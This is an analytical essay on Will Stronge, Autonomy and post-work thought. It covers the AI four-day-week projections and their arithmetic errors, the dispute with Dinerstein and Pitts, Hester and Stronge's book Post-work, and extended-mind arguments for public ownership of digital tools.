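Several months after ChatGPT's release, Autonomy turned to how large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise and answer questions, might affect working hours. On 20 November 2023, Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023) published *GPT-4 (Day Week)* in British and American editions. They projected that by 2033 AI could let 8.8 million British workers, 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week on the same pay, and about 27.9 million, or 88%, work at least 10% less.

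Several news outlets added the two groups together. Hurst (2023), in *Millions could be working a four-day week by 2033 thanks to AI*, wrote of "a further 27.9 million", which would bring the total to nearly 37 million people in a workforce of about 32 million. The larger group must therefore include the smaller one.

Garcia and colleagues combined three kinds of data. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists the tasks that make up each occupation. An exposure index scores occupations by how much AI could affect those tasks. The third source is a forecast from the bank Goldman Sachs, which *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) reports as an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for ten years. Compounded, that would make each hour of work about 16% more productive by the end of that period.

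The calculation then appears to divide this gain among occupations according to their exposure. Suppose bookkeepers gain 22%, shop managers 12% and roofers 3%. The bookkeepers count towards the four-day week, the shop managers only towards the 10% reduction, and the roofers towards neither. Counting the people in each occupation in each district gives the totals and a map. Since the average gain is about 16%, it is unsurprising that most workers reach 10% and a minority reach 20%.

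Garcia and colleagues' figures for London seem to contain an error, because they match a 20% cut in hours with a 20% gain in productivity. Someone who produces 20% more per hour for 80% of the hours produces only 96% of what they did before (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). Keeping output the same requires a 25% gain, which fewer workers would reach. A 20% gain is only enough to cut a 40-hour week to 33 hours and 20 minutes. The calculation works if a "20% gain" means that each task takes 20% less time, but that isn't the usual meaning of productivity.

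The American edition contains a plainer mistake. Garcia and colleagues give 35 million workers as 28% of the US workforce and 128 million as 71%, but the first pair of figures implies a workforce of 125 million and the second implies 180 million. The 28% is probably wrong. They say that the ten best-placed states and districts are all above 25%, which would be odd if the national average were 28% but fits an average of about 19%, which is 35 million out of 180 million. The British figure is also 28%, so somebody may have copied it across. The figures in the Canadian edition, by Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2024), are consistent, since 5.6 million workers at 25% and 20 million at 91% both imply a workforce of about 22 million.

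This version of the four-day week would mostly benefit people who are already doing well, and nurses and care workers would gain much less from it than lawyers. The places at the top of the British list include the City of London, Wokingham and Elmbridge. Firstpost's *Will AI lead to a four-day workweek, reduce office hours?* (2023) lists lawyers, financial managers and accountants among the occupations most affected. Skidelsky had made a similar point in 2019 when he contrasted office firms with hospitals.

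Garcia and colleagues called this "an opportunity and not a destiny" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions*) and did not forecast what employers would do. They proposed "automation hubs" in which unions and industry would agree on how to introduce the technology and cut hours. The hubs closely resemble Automation UK, the body in the 2019 report. Stronge told Prakash (2023), in *AI should make the 4-day work week possible for millions of workers*, that the aim was to see what "a full optimization of the tech would do". He expected a new level of productivity once language models became as common as e-mail.

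Later estimates of the productivity gain from AI vary widely. In September 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* put the cumulative gain at 1.5% by 2035, about a tenth of what Garcia and colleagues assumed in *GPT-4 (Day Week)*. That would take 35 minutes off a 40-hour week. AI models have improved a great deal since that estimate, though, and the gain they assumed may still prove too low. Their assumption that workers would receive the gain as shorter hours is more doubtful.

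### Free time or more work

Carl Benedikt Frey, the Oxford economist whose estimate of jobs at risk appeared in the 2019 report, told Prakash that any technology that raises productivity can in principle let people work less. But over the twentieth century, he said, "people decided to continue to work", perhaps because they preferred higher incomes. Stronge had already rejected most of this explanation in 2018, when he and Guizzo argued that people work long hours because they have to. Frey added that such choices depend on institutions as well as preferences, so the two views are closer than they sound. For example, someone whose employer offers only full-time jobs can't choose a shorter week there instead of a pay rise.

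Employers also have a say, and their likely response, according to DailyAI, is that staff can use AI to deliver 20% more in the same hours. If a firm uses the whole gain to shorten hours, none of it is left for profits, lower prices or pay rises. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson also doubt that the benefits of new technology spread to workers automatically.

Stronge told Horgan in July 2023 that he did not expect an imminent "jobs apocalypse" from automation. He expected workers to lose control over their work gradually, as employers kept using new tools to speed it up and make labour cheaper, which they had done for centuries. *GPT-4 (Day Week)*, which he co-wrote and which was published four months later, is slightly at odds with this view because it recommends shorter hours partly as a way of avoiding mass unemployment. He could say that the recommendation was a precaution against something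 he thought unlikely. His prediction of a gradual loss of control is also much harder to test than a prediction of sudden job losses, because it might not show up in employment figures.

So far there is little sign that time saved by AI has led to shorter hours. Warwick (2025), of the World Economic Forum, reported that 2.7 million British workers, almost 11%, had a four-day week, but that the momentum of the trials had slowed. That figure could include people on reduced pay or working four long days, and many would have had the arrangement before they used a chatbot. Earthly, a London climate company that Prakash described in 2023, had already cut its hours when ChatGPT was released. Its chief executive was pleased with the new tools because they would let the company "do more".

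In the United States, people in occupations near the top quarter for exposure to AI work about 2.25 hours a week longer than those near the bottom quarter, and roughly half of that gap remains after allowing for lasting differences between occupations. The data go back well before ChatGPT and show a correlation, so they don't prove that AI lengthened anyone's day. But if employers were passing the gains on as free time, one would expect the opposite pattern. The work may also be getting more tiring. In a Boston Consulting Group study, people who constantly supervised several AI tools reported more mental fatigue, which the researchers called "AI brain fry".

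That study appears in Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), an article about the American economist Alex Tabarrok. He argues that 40% unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing, because both cut total work by two fifths. Stronge and Harper had made the same argument about automation in 2019. Like them, Tabarrok wants more public holidays. He also wants the government to declare an "AI dividend".

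## Writing on post-work and technology with and after Helen Hester, 2018 to 2026

Stronge's main collaborator on post-work theory is Helen Hester, a professor at the University of West London who writes about gender, technology and the home. She belongs to Laboria Cuboniks, a feminist collective, and wrote *Xenofeminism* (2018), about how technology could serve feminist ends. She joined Autonomy's advisory board in 2018 and contributed to its report on the shorter working week in 2019.

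Hester thinks many post-work writers have neglected housework and care. In *After Work* (2023), she and Srnicek looked at a century of domestic work in the United States and five northern European countries. According to Publishers Weekly's review, they argue that inventions such as the washing machine created more work and no extra free time. They are more hopeful about sharing the work, as some Russians did after the revolution in communal homes with shared laundries.

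Hester's university, the University of West London, has presented her work with Autonomy as an example of research that changed policy. Its *Gender, Technology and Work* says Labour's 2019 promise of a 32-hour week followed Autonomy's proposals "exactly". This is exaggerated, because Labour's timetable was several years slower. Spain's Valencian region is a better example. Its government commissioned a report from Autonomy on the future of work, with Hester as an adviser, and eight months after the report was published it set aside €4 million for companies that wanted to try a four-day week without cutting pay.

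### The dispute with Dinerstein and Pitts

Hester and Stronge's first joint article replied to critics, chiefly Ana Dinerstein, a political sociologist at Bath, and Frederick Harry Pitts, a lecturer in management at Bristol. Pitts had worked in call centres and had once supported post-work. He told a journalist, in an article republished by the Green European Journal, that he had come to suspect the creative, high-minded life post-work promised was the one its academic supporters already led.

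Pitts and Dinerstein (2017), in *Postcapitalism, Basic Income and the End of Work*, argue that post-work writers are wrong to target work, which can't be what makes a society capitalist because people worked in every earlier kind of society. On their Marxist account, the distinctive features of capitalism come before and after work. Most people own no land or machinery and so have to sell their labour to live, and what they make has no value in the market until somebody buys it.

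Suppose robots replace the bakers at a bakery, and the bakers live on a basic income. They no longer have to get up at four in the morning, but they still don't own the ovens and have to buy their bread from whoever does.

Dinerstein and Pitts (2018) also argue, in *From Post-Work to Post-Capitalism?*, that a basic income could make things worse, because workers can bargain over a wage, whereas a payment from the state puts each citizen directly under the government's power. They point to India, where they saw the idea becoming part of Narendra Modi's authoritarian nationalism. They prefer the organisations that unemployed workers set up in Argentina, which brought money and power down from the state to local groups. They call this a "concrete utopia" because it grows out of struggles already under way. They see post-work as an "abstract" utopia, a picture of a finished society in which those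 conflicts have disappeared.

Stronge published a first response in 2017. He and Hester wrote a longer one between summer 2018 and spring 2019 for a special issue of The Political Quarterly. It did not appear there because of "editorial differences", and Autonomy published it in September 2020.

Hester and Stronge (2020) complain that Dinerstein and Pitts combined two quite different books, *Inventing the Future* and Paul Mason's *Postcapitalism*, into a single "post-work prospectus" and treated it as the whole field. Dinerstein and Pitts left out Kathi Weeks, who builds on the 1970s Wages for Housework campaign, and then criticised post-work writers for saying little about social reproduction.

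They are right about this. The Bristol copy of the abstract of *From post-work to post-capitalism?* describes the post-work vision as "mainly represented" by Mason, Srnicek and Williams. In their 2017 paper, Pitts and Dinerstein even use Weeks's phrase "productivist mandates" against post-work, as if she were an outside critic of the movement rather than its best-known theorist.

Dinerstein and Pitts had reasons for their choice, though. Autonomy's *Post-work* reading list calls *Inventing the Future* a "pivotal text" for theorists of work since 2015. Hester and Stronge also admit that *Inventing the Future*, like the sociologist David Frayne's *The Refusal of Work*, defines work as paid employment, which leaves out most housework. They call this a problem but not a reason to dismiss post-work altogether. They add that the line between care and paid work is blurred. Health, education, food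 service, accommodation and social work provide 23 to 28% of jobs in wealthier economies, by Hester and Srnicek's estimate, so a theory of paid work already has a lot to do with care.

The reply is less careful about working hours. Hester and Stronge say the 2017 paper made no reference to a shorter working week, the demand they think best identifies a post-work text, but Pitts and Dinerstein list "reduced working hours" among the movement's demands. Pitts and Dinerstein do direct their criticism at the other two demands, automation and basic income, and this matters more than the error. A shorter week needs no payment from the state, and unions can bargain over it as they do over wages. Most of the case against a basic income therefore doesn't apply to a shorter week, the policy on which Stronge has spent most of his time.

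Hester and Stronge reply that post-work writers use utopias as "a vector rather than a terminus", to show a direction of travel. They see a basic income as a lever that would exist alongside wages for the foreseeable future. A warehouse worker whose rent was covered could afford to stay on strike for longer, so a basic income would strengthen wage bargaining. This answers one half of the objection well, but they say less about the other half, the power of the state. A government that pays everyone can also cut everyone's payment or attach conditions to it, and people who live mainly on that payment cannot strike in protest.

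Failing to explain who would own the means of production is a problem only for some post-work writers. Srnicek and Williams put "postcapitalism" in the subtitle of *Inventing the Future*, so they should explain this, but a writer who only advocates a four-day week doesn't need to.

Hester and Stronge prefer to describe post-work as a set of texts with "family resemblances", written by anarchists, communists and social democrats who often disagree. The description is accurate, but it makes post-work hard to criticise, because a defender can nearly always point to another text without the fault. Breen and Deranty (2024), in *A Critique of Postwork Arguments*, deal with this sensibly by treating post-work as a group of claims that not every postwork theorist holds, so that a critic can address them one at a time.

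Jean-Philippe Deranty also disagrees with post-work more deeply than Dinerstein and Pitts do. In his book *The Case for Work*, which New Books Network's *Jean-Philippe Deranty* summarises, he accepts that many jobs are harmful but thinks the harm is serious because work matters. He concludes that societies should organise work differently rather than try to leave it behind. Farsight's *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away* gives one of his reasons, which is that work binds communities together. A four-day week would probably leave most of those bonds in place, so this objection applies more to ending work than to reducing it.

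Dinerstein and Pitts returned to the subject in their 2021 book *A World Beyond Work?*. Labour had by then lost the 2019 election under Jeremy Corbyn, and they thought post-work had lost its route into government. They acknowledged that some leading post-work writers had become less sure that technology would bring about the change they wanted. The two thought full automation was far from likely and a very weak basis for a political programme. Advances in AI since then have made full automation look much less unlikely. It still seems a weak basis for a programme, since employers can use a machine to cut either hours or staff, as Autonomy's 2019 report pointed out.

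### The book *Post-work*

Hester and Stronge's *Post-work: What It Is, Why It Matters and How We Get There* came out on 20 February 2025, about four years later than they planned. They first meant to write a short primer on the shorter working week, basic income and, as Stronge put it in a blog post, *Post-Work* (2025), "whatever 'full automation' might mean". While they were writing, governments and unions took up the four-day week, dozens of basic income experiments began, and Aaron Benanav and Jason E. Smith published sceptical books on automation. A primer would have been out of date, so they wrote a longer book that also draws on history, disability theory and the philosophy of mind.

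They also wanted to show that post-work is a tradition distinct from socialism. Socialists have often demanded shorter hours, but others on the left have taken the opposite position. Stronge's examples are Lenin, who admired the American engineer Frederick Taylor's methods for getting more out of each worker, and Sharon Graham of the union Unite, who dismissed the 4 Day Week Campaign.

*Post-work* (Hester and Stronge, 2025) has five main chapters, on shorter working weeks, universal income, technology, freedom and utopianism. Its introduction is called "What We Will", after the old labour slogan for eight hours of work, eight of rest and eight for what we will.

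In his 2023 interview with Horgan, when the book was nearly finished, Stronge divided post-work into the criticism of modern work and the attempt to imagine what should replace it. The earliest use of the term he had found was in a 1998 manifesto, but the arguments go back to the nineteenth century, when industry turned work into something people "have" or "look for".

#### Basic income and technology

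The second chapter is about basic income, which Stronge had studied on a postdoctoral fellowship. He traces the idea partly to Eleanor Rathbone, a British campaigner who argued from the First World War onwards that the state should pay mothers and widows. Stronge had already argued that a basic income would let people turn down bad jobs. *Post-Work Socialism* (2022) quotes David Calnitsky, who thinks it would also give them "the power to say no" to domination at home.

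Even if everyone has that power, somebody still has to clean hospitals at night. Employers could raise the pay for such jobs, and machines could do some of them, but higher pay for cleaners would mean higher taxes or less money for something else. The remaining option is to share the work more evenly. Hester and Stronge's view of social reproduction comes close to this. Stronge told Horgan that it isn't enough to praise and thank the people who do this work. If cooking and caring are work, society should try to reduce them and distribute them more fairly, as with any other work.

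Stronge complained in his blog post that critics attack a straw man when they dismiss post-work as a naive faith that automation will save people from their jobs. In 2020 he and Hester wanted "green, labour-saving technology" to do as much as possible, but only if workers got the time it saved, the same condition as in the 2019 report. The critics' impression is still understandable, since Stronge had co-written *GPT-4 (Day Week)*, which projected how many people AI could move to a shorter week.

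#### Freedom, health and purpose

Horgan asked Stronge why the problem should be work itself and not just bad jobs. He gave her three arguments, the first of which was about freedom. It begins, as his thesis did, with the fact that most people have to sell their time to live. He borrowed the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's description of companies as private governments, where employees give up their freedom when they come to work. He also mentioned the republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person is kind.

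This is a good argument for giving employees more power, but a less direct one for shorter hours. Someone whose week is cut to 32 hours is just as much under the manager's control during those hours. Stronge also wants to democratise work, by giving workers a say in its purpose and in how it is arranged and shared out. But if they had that say, the argument from freedom would give them less reason to cut their hours.

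On health, Stronge argues that the search for profit pushes employers to get as much as they can out of people's bodies, giving the example of construction workers who have to retire early. Profit can't be the whole explanation, because nurses in public hospitals wear out too. His third argument is about purpose. Politicians celebrate new jobs even when the jobs are stressful and badly paid, but Stronge thinks societies should first decide what they want to do with their time, especially as they need to deal with climate change. He also cites Bronnie Ware's book about the regrets of dying patients, many of whom wished they had worked less. The book is one carer's recollections, so it is weak evidence of how common the regret is.

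David Spencer, who had earlier criticised the "business case" for a four-day week, challenges the claim that these problems are built into work. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, cites survey evidence that job quality differs greatly between countries, which suggests that governments and unions can improve it. Many people also find their work meaningful. He wants technology to make work both shorter and better, as Marx and William Morris did, and thinks post-work writers forget about making it better. Like Dinerstein and Pitts, he concentrates on Srnicek, Williams and Mason, along with the anthropologist David Graeber.

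Stronge is closer to Spencer than that criticism suggests, since he and Hester ask in the book's official summary how to "take the pleasures of work with us". Stronge and Spencer still disagree about how to interpret the best jobs. Spencer sees a well-paid, interesting job as evidence that work can be good. Stronge could answer that even someone with such a job can't pay the rent without keeping an employer happy.

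#### Why write utopias at all?

Stronge told Horgan that the utopian side of post-work excites him most and is also the riskiest, because visions are "absolute clickbait for attack". He is dissatisfied with radicals who say the details will sort themselves out in the struggle, and with those who want to go back to the 1970s. He thinks stating a demand helps people stop treating present arrangements as permanent. The four-day week is some evidence for this. It was a fringe idea when he and Hester began their book, and by the time they finished, employers in several countries had tried it. But most of those employers probably wanted to recruit and keep staff, which is different from wanting a post-work society.

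Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. The praise on booksellers' pages comes from endorsers, including the journalist Andy Beckett and the feminist writer Lola Olufemi, who liked its account of "negative freedom", meaning time free from the constraints of work.

### Who should own the tools people think with?

The philosophy of mind in *Post-work* comes from the theory of the extended mind, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers set out in 1998. Stronge has written two essays about it for Autonomy, published in January 2025 and January 2026.

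In Clark and Chalmers's standard example, two people want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries and trusts without question. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook does the job that her memory does, and they conclude that the notebook is part of his mind.

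In the first essay, Stronge applies the theory to disability. He retells Clark's story of a researcher, Carolyn Baum, who studied people with dementia living alone in an American inner city. Their test results suggested they shouldn't have been able to cope. When she visited them, she found labelled doors, message boards, photographs with names, and pans left in plain sight. People who lose such surroundings, for instance by moving suddenly into a care home, can get much worse. Stronge concludes that disability depends partly on what a society chooses to build, and that planners and policymakers should treat homes, streets and devices as part of how people think.

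In the second essay, *The ethics of extension*, Stronge (2026) turns to technology companies. Chalmers had suggested that if a phone is part of its owner's mind, stealing it is more like assault than theft. Stronge points out that neither Chalmers nor Clark considers the companies that decide what the phone does. Unlike Otto's notebook, a phone can show its owner advertisements and send its manufacturer what they write. Stronge also asks what it means to pay "a monthly rent to access part of my (extended) mind".

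Stronge thinks the theory is a very strong reason to turn such infrastructure from private into common property. He proposes open-source standards, cooperative ownership, public control over device design, and limits on designs meant to capture attention. Everyone would have a right to good devices and software. A public AI agency, modelled on a health service, would provide access to AI and regulate it. He also likes the philosopher Seth Lazar's idea of AI systems that people run on their own machines to deal with digital platforms on their behalf.

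Many philosophers would object to the starting point, the theory of the extended mind. Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, whose work is listed in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Extended Mind* (2014), think a tool can help someone think without being part of their mind, much as a ladder helps someone reach a shelf without being part of their arm. *Overcoming Deadlock* (2019) defends the theory on partly ethical grounds. That defence would be awkward for Stronge, because people who accept the theory on the grounds that it would protect phone users better can't then use it as independent proof that phone users deserve the protection.

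Even if the theory is true, it doesn't by itself justify public ownership. Private companies make pacemakers, which are more obviously part of a person than phones are. Patients want pacemakers to be safe and protected from tampering, which calls for strict regulation, but few would feel freer if the state owned them. If a phone is part of its user's mind, the natural conclusion is that the user should control it, and letting other people vote on how it works might be as intrusive as letting a company decide. Of Stronge's proposals, AI that people run themselves fits the theory best, and public control over design fits it worst. People can already run some AI models on their own computers, although the most capable still run in companies' data centres.

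Stronge may not need the theory of the extended mind. He compares Google to a private gas company and cites publicly owned water and electricity as a precedent, but people support public water because everyone needs water and can't easily change supplier, not because of a theory about the mind. Luise Freese (2026) makes the same kind of case about AI in *The Cognitive Landlord*. She says companies don't literally own anyone's thoughts, but people increasingly rent the systems they use to remember and reason, and the owners set the price and the rules. Her argument is easier to defend than Stronge's, and a sceptic about the extended mind could accept it. It would also give a government a practical test for when to step in, based on how hard it is for people to leave.
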